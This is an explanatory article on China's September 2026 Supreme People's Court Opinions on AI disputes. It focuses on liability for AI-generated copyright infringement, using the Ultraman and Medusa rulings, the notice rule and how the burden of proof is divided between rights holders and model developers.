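# AI-generated content, copyright infringement and patents in China's September 2026 judicial AI rules

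## What the Supreme People's Court issued and what force it has

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, decides cases and instructs lower courts on how to apply the law. On 7 September 2026 it issued its first general instructions on disputes about artificial intelligence, the Opinions on hearing AI disputes according to law ("the Opinions"). The document is numbered Fa Fa No. 10 of 2026 and took effect the same day. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the court, presented it to the press with Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, and Zhou Jiahai and Si Yanli of its research office.

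The Opinions are directed at judges, whereas China's earlier AI rules came mostly from regulators and set out what companies must do before and while they run a service, such as registering algorithms, passing security assessments and labeling generated content. Those rules gave judges little help with lawsuits over what an AI system had produced, and courts sometimes reached different results on similar facts.

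Their 24 articles fall into five parts. Articles 1 and 2 contain aims and principles. Articles 3 to 11 deal with torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation, and range from face-swapping and voice cloning to accidents with self-driving cars. Articles 17 to 20 concern procedure, evidence and crime, and Articles 21 to 24 the courts' own working methods. The third part, Articles 12 to 16, covers intellectual property. In its own release, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (最高人民法院, 2026), the court lists five subjects for these five articles, and the numbers below follow the order of that list:

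- Article 12: liability for infringement, above all where AI output infringes someone's copyright.
- Article 13: the liability of those who write or supply open-source software, which anyone may use and change under a public licence.
- Article 14: patents for inventions that involve AI, including who counts as the inventor.
- Article 15: the performance of technology contracts.
- Article 16: the use of data.

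### A policy document, and why courts follow it

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, and its standing committee pass statutes such as the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Patent Law, and every court must apply them. Statutes leave many questions about their application open, so the Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations, which are formal instruments that lower courts can cite as a basis for judgment. The court amended its interpretation on copyright disputes shortly before it published the Opinions. According to Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026), the changes took effect on 1 September and concern, among other things, how courts apply fair use.

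The Opinions are a policy document and rank below judicial interpretations. Their number carries the prefix Fa Fa, which the court uses for plans, opinions and similar papers, while judicial interpretations carry Fa Shi. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that opinions of this kind create no new law and only guide courts in applying existing law. The preamble names the statutes on which the court relies, among them the Civil Code, the Copyright Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law. The Patent Law is covered only by the phrase "other relevant laws", although one article is about patents. A judge who holds a company liable for an infringing picture will therefore base the judgment on the Copyright Law or the Civil Code, and will use the Opinions to decide how those provisions apply to the facts. Sun Haoliang,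 a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, calls this method "translation" in the Legal Daily's (法治日报) *规则转译* (2026). On this view, the court has applied ordinary civil law to new settings rather than building a separate system for AI.

The text is not law, but a trial judge would follow it mostly because it comes from the Supreme People's Court. The court stands at the top of the system and can reopen lower courts' judgments, so a judge who ignores its reading of the Civil Code risks reversal. The court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, reviewed the draft line by line, as the People's Court Daily (人民法院报) reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). Article 22 provides for continuing supervision, with help from the People's Court case database, a collection of rulings that the court has selected for other judges to consult. The court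 can also issue policy documents with an express order. When it sent its five-year plan for intellectual property to the provincial high courts in April 2026, it asked them in the opening cover notice to carry the plan out conscientiously (*人民法院知识产权司法保护实施方案（2026—2030年）*, 最高人民法院, 2026).

Under the sixteenth point of that same plan, judges seeking uniform results should start from laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations, and refer to guiding cases and the case database, according to the translation that accompanies National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Implementation Plan for Judicial Protection* (2026). The list does not include policy documents such as the Opinions. The Opinions have great weight in practice, but they cannot override a statute, and a future AI law would displace them wherever the two conflict. China has no AI law yet, but in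 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of speeding up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所).

On the day of the release, Zhou Jiahai, Si Yanli and other drafters published a long commentary titled "Understanding and Application", which An Ranran (安, 2026) summarises for the business news service Yicai in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. The commentary is not binding, but it is the best evidence of what the drafters meant, and it also covers matters that the Opinions' 24 articles do not. One example is the "red flag" rule in Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Under this rule, an online service that knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights, and did not take necessary measures, is jointly liable with the user, even if nobody had sent it a complaint. The Opinions contain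 no red-flag article for AI, but the adjudication committee made clear that courts may still apply Article 1197 to AI companies.

### Developers, providers and users

The Opinions place responsibility on people or companies, never on the AI system. The court sorts them into three roles. A developer builds a model, a provider offers it to others as a service, and a user generates content with it.

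One company can hold two of these roles. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm, is both developer and provider because it trains its own language models and runs a public chatbot on them. It also publishes many of its models for download. If another company installs one on its own servers and sells access, that company is the provider and DeepSeek is only the developer. An employee who uses that service to write an advertisement is a user, and the employer who publishes it probably is too. Because the roles depend on what each defendant did in the case at hand, a court may have to assign them separately for each one.

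### Liability for fault

Chinese law has three standards of tort liability. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, who then loses a job. Under no-fault liability, the company behind the chatbot would have to pay because its system caused the harm, even if the company had been careful. Under presumed fault, the company would have to pay unless it could show that it had taken proper care. Under ordinary fault liability, the injured person generally has to prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently, for instance by leaving the false statement up after a complaint.

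Article 3 of the Opinions makes ordinary fault the default standard. Courts must apply the general fault provision, Article 1165, paragraph 1, of the Civil Code, unless a statute expressly prescribes a stricter standard. For example, the maker of a self-driving car is subject to stricter product liability rules because the car is a physical product that can injure people. Software that only generates text or images normally falls under the default, as do most of the intellectual property disputes in Articles 12 to 16.

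Zhao notes that the court chose this standard to avoid imposing heavy liability on an industry at an early stage. Shen Weixing, who directs an institute for law and AI at Tsinghua University, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, that the most contested point during the drafting was the fear that rules would hold back technology. Fault liability partly addresses that fear, since a company without fault does not pay. But it leaves victims of a careful company without compensation, as well as those who cannot prove that a company was careless. The second group may be larger, because the evidence of carelessness is usually on the company's computers. The court has tried to ease that problem for copyright owners with a special rule on evidence.

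How does a judge recognise fault in a company whose system behaves in ways that nobody planned? Article 3 supplies a list of factors. Some describe the system and its setting:

- the specific use to which someone put it
- its degree of autonomy
- the transparency of the technology and of the information about it
- the potential risk and how far the effects could reach

For developers and providers, the judge also considers what they did to prevent infringement and what was technically possible. A court can therefore expect a provider to run a filter that competitors have used for years, but probably not a safeguard that exists only in research papers. For users, the judge considers how far they could foresee and control the damage. Article 12 has a separate list for copyright, which also includes the source of the training data and each party's profit.

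Article 3 does not rank these factors or set a threshold, so two courts could both follow the text and still disagree on the same facts. In the largely approving article *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang Jianzhong (方建中, 2026) lists the standard of fault among the points where the rules are still hard to apply.

Under Article 2, judges dividing responsibility should also consider how general and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in how they work, how far their risks spread and how much control someone has over them. A company that keeps a closed model on its own servers can block a prompt, filter an output or withdraw the service. Once a developer has released an open model, other people can run copies on their own machines, and the developer can do very little about what they generate. General and specialised models differ more in how well their makers can foresee their use. The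 maker of a tool for drafting contracts knows roughly what people will do with it, unlike the maker of an all-purpose chatbot. Article 2 does not exempt open or general models, and it leaves open how much weight each difference should have. Fang also lists the boundary of exemption for open and closed models among the unfinished parts.

### The courts behind the earlier cases

Chinese judges had been deciding AI disputes for years before the Opinions, and many of the best-known rulings came from specialised courts. In 2017 and 2018, China set up three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, to try disputes that arise online, largely through online hearings. They are courts of first instance, so the losing side can appeal. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Hainan also have intellectual property courts, which hear technically difficult cases such as patent disputes. The Beijing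 intellectual property court also reviews decisions of the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which examines and grants patents. Since 2019, most patent appeals have gone directly to a national intellectual property court inside the Supreme People's Court.

Ordinary courts also decide AI copyright cases. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rulings on AI and copyright from late 2025, including one from the Beijing Internet Court and another from the district court of Huangpu in Shanghai. None of these judgments binds other courts as a precedent does in England or the United States. A ruling from Hangzhou may persuade a judge in Guangzhou, but that judge is free to decide differently, which is much of the reason guidance from the Supreme People's Court was needed.

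### How the document came about

The Supreme People's Court set up a drafting group in 2025. The group reviewed questions about AI that judges had sent to the court system's internal advice site, studied rulings in the case database and foreign law, and consulted local courts, companies, academics and government departments. In March 2026 Li Jian said publicly that guiding opinions were coming and, as MLex (2026) reported, promised a cautious, case-by-case approach.

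The five-year plan, which covers the court's work on intellectual property from 2026 to 2030, followed on 17 April. In its ninth point, on AI, the court asked judges to handle disputes over training material and infringing output prudently. It also announced research into who owns AI output and how to divide responsibility among developers, operators ("providers" in the Opinions) and users. To decide whether AI output reflects a person's original choices, judges were asked to examine that person's instructions, selections and changes. Three days later Tao Kaiyuan and Li Jian met the press, and *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reported that the drafting was under way. The officials also said that Chinese courts had concluded 908 cases in the related area of data ownership and trading in 2025, 25.6 percent more than the year before.

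The State Council, China's cabinet, was moving in the same direction. In the summer it issued its own intellectual property plan for the five years to 2030, which calls for better rules on algorithms and AI output, exploratory rules on intellectual property in data, and research into open-source licences. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubted that all this could come at once. In *AI知识产权保护写入“十五五”规划* (第一财经 [Yicai], 4 August 2026), Xiao suggested that the realistic course was to make workable rules in key areas first, then proceed through cases, pilot schemes and industry standards.

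A month later the court did more or less that. The adjudication committee had asked for additions to the draft, including protection for dead people's likenesses, a separate article on crime, and a duty on judges to guide the parties through the evidence and to bring in technical experts where a case needs them. It also approved leaving two questions open: whether AI output can have copyright, and whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. The drafters had deliberately written no rule on either because opinions were too far apart. Until the court is ready to settle these questions, it intends to guide judges with reference cases and answers on its advice site.

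## The Ultraman cases: who is liable for an infringing output

Before the Opinions appeared, courts in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai had ruled on who is liable when an AI service produces a picture of somebody else's character. The Guangdong and Zhejiang cases are about Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese television series. The Shanghai case is about Medusa, a snake queen in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. Each court reached a different result, and Article 12 now gives judges one set of factors for all such disputes.

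### Guangzhou: a website that drew Ultraman on request

The Guangzhou Internet Court gave its judgment on 8 February 2024. The defendant ran a website called Tab, which had a chatbot and a drawing tool that used another company's model. Tab sent each instruction to that model and showed the user the picture that came back. Anyone who typed "generate an Ultraman" received a picture substantially similar to the artworks in which the plaintiff held rights.

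The court found that the pictures copied all or part of the Ultraman figure's original expression and added new features. The operator had therefore infringed the right of reproduction, which covers copies, and the right of adaptation, which covers new versions that keep the original expression. In *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, JT&N lawyers Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026) call the ruling the world's first final judgment against a generative AI service for copyright infringement.

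The judges considered how the operator ran the website, not how the other company had trained its model. They took their standard of care from the Interim Measures on generative AI services, a 2023 regulation. Tab had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing copyright and put no conspicuous label on the pictures. The magazine 新民周刊 (2025) reports that the operator had also breached the rules on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for media that AI has made or altered.

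The court examined the operator's care, even though it had found that the operator itself had copied, because a rights holder in China can generally stop an infringement without proving fault but must prove fault to obtain damages. The court ordered the operator to add keyword filters and similar measures so that the service would no longer produce pictures substantially similar to the protected works. It also awarded the plaintiff 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 US dollars), including reasonable expenses, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

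On Cai and Qiu's reading, Tab had considerable control over what its service delivered and its own duty to keep that output in check, so it could not avoid liability by objecting that the user had requested the picture and another company's model had generated it.

### Hangzhou: a platform for users' own models

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 in a case about a platform where people make and share image models. The platform supplied base models, known as checkpoints, and a tool for training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that makes a base model reproduce a given character or style.

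A LoRA is an add-on that leaves the base model unchanged. Suppose one layer of an image model is a grid W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Retraining the full layer would mean adjusting a million numbers. LoRA training instead produces two narrow grids, B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns, which together contain only 16,000 numbers. The layer then uses W + BA, the original grid plus the product of the two narrow ones. An amateur can train a LoRA on a couple of dozen pictures and share it as a small file.

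A user of the platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, picked a base model, adjusted the settings and trained a LoRA add-on. The cover picture and samples on the add-on's page were substantially similar to the protected figure. Other users could save the add-on, share it by link, or combine it with a base model and their own prompt to make new Ultraman pictures, which they could also publish.

The rights holder sued the platform. The judges said that an AI service's liability depended on the setting and the particular act. The act here was putting the pictures and the model online, which falls under the right of communication through information networks. Users had done that, not the platform, so the platform had not directly infringed. But it should have known what its users were publishing and had not taken the necessary measures, so it was liable as a contributory infringer for helping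 them infringe.

The platform had to delete the published Ultraman pictures and LoRA models immediately, stop offering those models and take effective steps against further infringement. It also had to pay 30,000 yuan (about 4,200 dollars), again including expenses. The court refused the rights holder's request for the deletion of all material and data connected with Ultraman, because users might lawfully study or enjoy pictures that they kept in their own accounts and did not share, and the rights holder or its licensees might want to use such pictures on the platform. The judges also said that training on the works could be fair use, which is a separate dispute.

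The Hangzhou Intermediate Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. The plaintiff had appealed only on unfair competition and some other claims, so the appeal judges expressly declined to address the remark about fair use.

### Shanghai: the Medusa models

The Medusa case began in the Jinshan district court in Shanghai. The defendants were an AI image platform, which Cai and Qiu call H Company, and one of its users, surnamed Li. Li took more than twenty pictures of Medusa from the series and used the platform's "Train LoRA" function to train two models on them, then published and sold the models. Other users could then enter their own prompts to generate pictures that were identical or substantially similar to the character.

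Ma and colleagues date the first judgment to 3 November 2025. The district court held Li directly liable for infringing the rights of reproduction and communication, and cleared the platform. Li appealed, and on 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court agreed with both findings but changed the reasoning about reproduction. The appeal judges reasoned that training a LoRA on pictures does not complete a copy, because the resulting file contains a statistical compression of the pictures and cannot necessarily reproduce any of them. In their view, Li infringed the reproduction right only when the model, on a user's instruction, produced something substantially similar to Medusa.

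The appeal court cleared the platform for several reasons. H Company had provided a technical service and had not itself copied or spread the pictures. It reviewed models before publication, blocked plainly illegal content and had a reporting function on each model's page. Once it received notice, it promptly deleted the material, blocked it or cut the links. The judges also thought ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement, because deciding whether Li's output was substantially similar to Medusa took a good deal of judgment.

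### Why the results differ

Tab's operator was liable for its own act because its service delivered the Ultraman picture. In the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, a user had collected the pictures, trained the add-on and published it. Each platform was at most a helper, so it could be liable only if it was at fault.

This distinction is not entirely firm, because the Hangzhou platform also had a text-to-image function and, like Tab, returned finished pictures to people who typed prompts. Tab's model could already draw Ultraman from the character's name alone, whereas the Hangzhou pictures depended on a LoRA, an add-on that a user had made for the purpose. A platform that offers both methods could be a direct infringer for a picture from its base model and a contributory infringer for a nearly identical picture from a user's LoRA.

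The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings are harder to reconcile, since the two platforms were in much the same business. The Shanghai platform had a better record of precautions, and the judges there considered the infringement less obvious. The characters' names may also have mattered, although neither court based its ruling on them. "Ultraman" almost certainly refers to the protected hero. But Medusa is also a figure of Greek myth whom anyone may draw, so a reviewer cannot tell from the title alone whether a model named "Medusa" copies the animated character.

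The sums awarded are small, and for a company with many users, complying with the court orders probably costs more. Tab had to change how its service handled prompts, and the Hangzhou platform had to keep the same models from reappearing.

In the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, users rather than the companies had supplied the training material. Cai and Qiu describe this as a limit of all three rulings, but in Guangzhou users typed short instructions and the model came from a third party. None of the rulings settles whether a developer is liable when its own choice of training data leads its model to draw protected characters.

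### Article 12: control and duty of care

Under Article 12, the fact that AI generated an image does not by itself exempt anyone from liability. At the press conference, Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court explained that a party's responsibility must match its control over the output and its duty of care (Meng Yaxu 孟亚旭, *最高法发布重要《意见》*, 2026). The judge uses a list of factors to assess both, then decides whether and how seriously the party was at fault, and divides liability accordingly.

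In *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a comment for the Beijing News, Cheng Zijiao (程子姣, 2026) welcomes this as a way between two extremes. Nobody would answer for the damage if AI companies could always plead that they only supply a tool, but they would be afraid to invest if they were liable for everything their systems produce.

The People's Court Daily lists six factors in *以人为本智能向善* (人民法院报, 2026), and the list is open, so judges may add others.

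Li Jian described the type of service as the technology and the business model. A drawing tool that returns a finished picture can check both the prompt and the result. A site that only stores users' models for download can check what those users publish, but it cannot see what people later generate on their own computers.

**Industry** is the vaguest factor. It probably lets a judge consider which precautions are normal and affordable in the defendant's line of business, and how likely infringement is there. The operator of a fan-art site can expect users to generate images of Ultraman, but the operator of a tool that draws floor plans for architects has little reason to prepare for that.

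Li Jian asked who had "fed" the training data to the model. Responsibility moves toward the user if the user uploaded the pictures, as Li did with Medusa, and toward the developer if the developer chose the material. The rights holder rarely knows which of them supplied the data, and Article 12 has a separate rule on evidence for that problem.

The judge looks at what each person contributed to the disputed picture. Someone who types one word contributes little to the character's appearance, while someone who selects twenty stills, trains a model on them and adjusts it until the face is right contributes most of it.

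**Necessary measures.** The three judgments suggest the minimum: a complaint channel, a warning to users, labels on the output, some review before publication and quick removal after notice. Keyword filters, which came up in the Guangzhou order, have obvious limits. A user can leave out the name and describe a silver giant with a glowing light on his chest, and a filter for "Medusa" would also block requests for the Medusa of Greek myth. A provider that controls the output can compare finished pictures with a set of protected characters, which costs more but catches cases that a word list misses. How far a court may require such checks depends on what is technically possible, which Article 3 expressly includes as a consideration.

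Profit matters because whoever earns from a risky service can usually pay for precautions. The People's Court Daily reported that members of the court's adjudication committee said companies cannot take the profit without the responsibility. A general subscription fee is probably weaker evidence than a share in each sale of an infringing model.

All three courts ruled before the Opinions existed, so the table applies the factors to their cases in retrospect.

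| Factor | Guangzhou: Tab | Hangzhou: Ultraman LoRA | Shanghai: Medusa LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of service | Drawing tool that returns a finished picture | Platform for training, sharing and using models | Platform with the same kind of training tool |
| Industry | Service built on another company's model; prompt filters are feasible | Model sharing; full review is difficult, but a famous name is easy to find | Model sharing; the name also belongs to a mythical figure |
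| Source of training data | Another company's model; the court did not examine its data | A user uploaded Ultraman pictures | Li uploaded more than twenty pictures from the series |
| Each party's part | The user typed a short request; the service did the rest | One user trained and published the LoRA; others generated pictures; the platform supplied base models and tools | Li trained, published and sold two models; others generated pictures; the platform supplied the tools |
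| Necessary measures | No complaint channel, no warning to users, no clear label | Too little, although the platform should have known | Review before publication, reporting function, prompt action after notice |
| Profit | Weighs against the operator if it charged for pictures | Weighs against the platform if it earned from the LoRA | Li sold the models; any share for the platform would weigh against it |
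| Result | Operator directly liable: filters and 10,000 yuan | Platform liable for contributing: deletion and 30,000 yuan | Li directly liable; platform not liable |

A judge applying Article 12 could reach the same result in each case. The article would be less helpful with a company that trained its own model on films without permission and earns well from it, but filters more carefully than any competitor. The training data and the profit would count against the company and the filtering would count in its favour, but Article 12 does not rank these factors.

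Judges apply the same six factors to developers and providers, and a separate test to users. Differences between developers and providers will emerge only as courts apply those factors. Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was therefore being generous in telling An Ranran that China's highest court had for the first time set up a layered system of liability along the supply chain, with different limits for developers, providers and users.

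### When the user is liable

According to Li Jian, a user infringes if they knew or should have known of the earlier work, used AI to generate something substantially similar to it, and have no defence such as fair use. Substantial similarity concerns protected expression, such as a character's particular face, costume and proportions. Anyone may use the bare idea of a giant who fights monsters.

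Li's conduct in the Medusa case clearly meets this test. Li must have known the series, having cut twenty pictures of the character from it, and the models produced recognisable pictures of her. Li also sold them, which makes it hard to argue private use.

By contrast, suppose a baker asks an image service for a smiling fox in a chef's hat and prints the result on paper bags. The image closely resembles a drawing by an illustrator with a few dozen followers. The baker had never seen the drawing, did not name the illustrator in the prompt and had no reason to suspect a resemblance, so the knowledge condition is not met, however similar the two foxes are. If the illustrator then writes to the bakery and encloses the original drawing, the baker can no longer plead ignorance of it for bags printed after that date.

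In an ordinary copyright case, the claimant shows that the defendant had access to the earlier work, because two people can draw similar foxes by coincidence. With AI, the model may have been trained on the illustrator's drawing even though the baker never saw it. Since the test depends on what the user knew or should have known, a court should not treat the baker as knowing what was in the training data. The illustrator would have to bring the claim against the developer or the provider instead.

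Parties will argue more over "should have known" than over actual knowledge. A court can infer it from the character's fame, a reference picture the user uploaded or a prompt that names the character. Few judges will believe that someone who prints an Ultraman on lunchboxes arrived at the likeness by accident.

Even a user who knows the work may have a defence. The Copyright Law allows people to use published works for their own study, research or enjoyment, and the Hangzhou court relied on similar reasoning when it refused to order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman. A fan who generates an Ultraman picture and keeps it at home is probably not liable, but selling the picture would fall outside the exception.

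### The notice rule and whether it fits copyright

Article 7 of the Opinions has a simpler rule for providers, but it covers personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. Under the text the Supreme People's Court published, a provider is liable if its system generates infringing content and, after the injured person notifies it, it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the output. The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. If a user maliciously steered the system into producing the content, for example with an infringing prompt, the user is liable too, and the provider may have to block those instructions.

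This is modelled on the "safe harbour" in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which lawmakers wrote for companies that host what other people upload. A host that acts promptly on a proper notice is normally not liable for its users' infringements. According to Cheng, Zhou Jiahai, one of the drafters, defended extending this protection to AI because output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt, and a provider cannot foresee every prompt or inspect every answer. Zhou argued that a provider can act once someone has pointed out the problem.

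The rule seems to work for copyright too, since Zhou's reasoning is not specific to reputation or privacy, and Article 1195 covers civil rights in general, including copyright. The Shanghai appeal judges took a similar approach when they counted quick removal after notice in the platform's favour.

There are good reasons for caution, though. The drafters confined Article 7 to personality rights and wrote a different rule for copyright, in which necessary measures are only one of six factors. Copyright infringement can also be easier to foresee, since the provider of an image service can predict that people will ask for Ultraman, while no provider can know in advance that its chatbot will invent a criminal record for a particular person. If an image provider could always wait for a notice before acting, it would have no reason to install a filter first, and the Guangzhou ruling would lose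 much of its point. The Hangzhou platform was liable because it should have known of the infringement, which a rule based on notice alone would not cover. The "red flag" rule in Article 1197 of the Civil Code fills part of that gap, since it applies to obvious infringements even without notice.

The two situations also differ in what a notice can achieve. A published LoRA has a page and a file, and the platform can take both down as it would a pirated film. A drawing tool creates a picture only when someone asks for it, so deleting one copy does not stop the tool from generating another. To prevent that, the provider has to change the service by blocking prompts, checking outputs or altering the model. A useful notice would therefore include the prompts that produced the picture as well as the picture.

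Article 7 can thus be a reasonable guide for platforms that host users' models. For a service that generates the picture itself, prompt action after notice should count in the provider's favour under Article 12, but it should not protect a provider that ignored a predictable infringement. The Opinions allow this reading but do not require it.

### Scholars on the safe harbour

The legal scholar Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, supports treating AI platforms like hosts. Xiong attributes much of the confusion about liability to China's AI regulations, which do not clearly separate content providers from service providers. A content provider is liable for what it publishes, while a service provider is normally liable only if it was at fault. Courts in China and abroad have long extended the rules for storage services to new online services, and Xiong would do the same for AI platforms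 because they still count as network service providers under existing law.

Xiong's version of the safe harbour requires more than deleting content on request. If a certain prompt reliably produces the same infringing content, the necessary measures may include changing the model's parameters. After a valid notice, the provider should also label the parts of the output that involve someone else's work. It is sensible to limit parameter changes to content that recurs reliably, because altering a model is expensive and can make other outputs worse. That would be hard to justify for a likeness that appears once in ten thousand attempts.

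The argument against the analogy starts from differences that Xiong concedes. A host stores a file that a user made elsewhere, while an AI service helps make the content, which comes partly from the training data and partly from the prompt. The Guangzhou court gave these differences more weight than Xiong does and held the operator liable for copying. A company that chose the training data also arguably should not enjoy a protection meant for companies that did not help make the content.

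*论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建* (Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan, 2024) proposes a safe harbour designed for generative AI, with one stage for training and another for output. To qualify for protection at the output stage, a provider would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from its data, reduce overfitting, obstruct users who try to provoke infringing output and filter works at the owner's request. Duplicates and overfitting matter because a model trained on the same picture hundreds of times is more likely to reproduce it closely.

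Their proposal suits a large developer better than a business like Tab. A company that rents access to someone else's model can handle complaints and filter prompts, but it cannot remove duplicates from data it has never seen. The proposal would also require new rules, whereas judges can apply Xiong's analogy under the existing Civil Code. Article 7 of the Opinions is closer to Xiong's approach. The drafters extended the safe harbour by analogy because they saw AI infringement as closely similar to ordinary online infringement. For copyright, they left judges with the factors in Article 12, so a court can still follow the Guangzhou decision and treat a service that generates the picture as the infringer.

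### Unfair competition with AI-generated content

Article 12 also covers businesses that use AI to deceive the market, for example through passing off (making one's goods or business look like someone else's), false advertising, or faked sales or traffic figures. Anyone who does this is liable if the conduct infringes another's rights or amounts to unfair competition.

Li Jian described sellers who use generated text, pictures, videos and virtual people to fake popularity and good reviews, and others who swap faces to fabricate popular-science videos as advertising. Suppose a skincare shop generates five hundred customer reviews and a video in which a fictitious doctor recommends its cream. If every word and picture is new, no copyright owner has a claim. A competing shop that loses customers can still sue, because the Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits the deception and Article 12 makes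 clear that this applies even when the seller uses AI.

Consumers can separately claim punitive damages under the tort section of the Opinions if a seller uses AI to impersonate a celebrity and the conduct amounts to fraud. Zhou Jiahai defended the rule by saying that nobody can expect every consumer to see through such fakes, as Liu Yan (刘言, 2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*.

A character's owner can add an unfair competition claim to a copyright claim, but it is less certain to succeed. The Ultraman rights holder tried this in Hangzhou and appealed on that point, but won nothing further. Article 12's examples concern sellers who mislead customers, and a platform whose users share an Ultraman model is not obviously doing that. A toy company that used the same model to advertise its figures as official Ultraman merchandise would be different, because customers would be mistaken about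 whose goods they were buying.

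## A claim against a model developer: who must prove what

A copyright owner who sues an AI company can show the court the disputed picture, but can rarely show how the model produced it. The company holds the model's parameters, training logs and operating records, as Sun Haoliang points out in the Legal Daily. In an ordinary civil case each side must prove the facts it relies on, so a claimant who cannot see those records could lose even if the picture closely resembles the copyrighted work. Article 12 addresses this problem by dividing the burden of proof between the two sides.

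### The order of proof

According to Meng Yaxu's report of the press conference, Li Jian said that a rights holder who accuses a developer or provider must first present evidence that the developer's or provider's AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work.

A claimant may find it hard to prove that a particular service made a picture. An image printed on a phone case, for example, looks the same whichever model generated it. Since September 2025, China's labeling rules have required providers to put their name or a code in the metadata of each generated file. This helps a claimant who has the original file, but screenshots and prints do not carry the metadata. A claimant who has only a screenshot or print may have to try to generate the same picture on the service.

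A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the sources of the training data, the training process and how the model works. Where necessary, it must also supply the scientific theory behind its explanation. According to An Ranran, the court should order the developer to provide this material. Xiao Youdan told An that this was the most groundbreaking part of the rule because it amounts to compulsory disclosure and lets judges look inside the "black box".

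A list of sources can show whether the claimant's work was in the training data. Training records can show how often the model processed the work, whether the developer removed duplicates, and whether anyone later trained the model on a narrower set of pictures. The model's operation matters because some services look up reference pictures when a request comes in, or rewrite the user's prompt without telling the user. Either could produce a likeness even if the work was never in the training data. A judge needs scientific theory when common sense is not enough to check the developer's explanation, such as the argument that a model is very unlikely to reproduce a picture that appeared only once among two billion.

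Li Jian justified the rule on the grounds that AI is so complex and opaque that only the developer can obtain the evidence. Chinese patent law has a similar rule for manufacturing processes. If a patent covers a method of making a new product, a company that makes the same product must show that it uses a different method, because an outsider cannot see into its factory.

### Copying and fault

The developer's evidence at this stage mainly concerns whether copying took place. Fault is a separate question that matters mostly for damages, and under Article 3 the claimant normally has to prove it. A judge therefore cannot treat a developer as careless simply because it failed to explain its training data, so the evidence rule is compatible with ordinary fault liability.

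In practice, the same records will often matter for both. A developer needs them to show that it chose its sources carefully, and a judge may well think badly of a company that does not know what data it trained its model on.

Chinese judges accept a disputed fact when they find it highly likely. If the claimant and the developer have presented all their evidence and the judge still cannot tell whether the model copied a drawing or produced something similar by chance, the side that bears the risk of uncertainty loses. Li Jian explained who must bring evidence, but not who bears that risk.

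Under Article 59 of the Copyright Law, a defendant who relies on the owner's permission or on a statutory exception must prove it, so a developer who claims to have had a licence loses if the licence remains doubtful. The article does not cover a developer who says that its model never had contact with the drawing. The claimant probably still bears the risk of losing if that contact remains in doubt, because a policy document cannot change how statutes and judicial interpretations allocate that risk. A judge who reads Li Jian's explanation strictly could decide otherwise.

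### Whether the claimant must show access

Courts normally require proof of access as well as substantial similarity to find copying. Li Jian did not mention access among the preliminary facts, but the list in the Chinese wording is open-ended, so a court may ask the claimant for more than the two facts he named.

The purpose of the rule favours a presumption of access. A model has access to a work if the work is in its training data or in other material the system uses, and usually only the developer can check this. The rule would be of little help if the claimant had to prove access before the developer had to disclose anything. A developer could rebut the presumption with records showing that the work was never in either.

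Similarity alone would be a weak basis for this presumption. A model trained two years ago is unlikely to have copied a drawing first released last month. A court could reasonably ask the claimant to show that the work was publicly available before the developer finished training the model, and then apply the presumption. Most claimants could show this with a dated post or a publishing contract. The presumption would be strongest for a character such as Ultraman, whose image is widespread online, and weaker for a drawing on a page that few people had visited.

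### Articles 17 to 20: experts, tests and false evidence

The fourth part of the Opinions, Articles 17 to 20, applies to copyright claims as well as other AI disputes. Under Article 17, judges must explain to the parties what they need to prove and guide them to produce their evidence fully and in time. According to the People's Court Daily, judges should draw on four groups of people for technical questions. People's assessors are members of the public who sit alongside professional judges. Appraisers give formal expert opinions. Expert assistants are specialists whom the parties bring to court to comment on technical evidence. Technical investigators work for the court and advise the judge.

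Sun also writes that when a party cannot obtain evidence, the court may investigate on its own authority or order the evidence preserved, which means copying or sealing it before anyone can alter it. If a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 judicial interpretation on evidence in intellectual property cases contains a similar presumption, which also covers parties who destroy evidence or submit false evidence.

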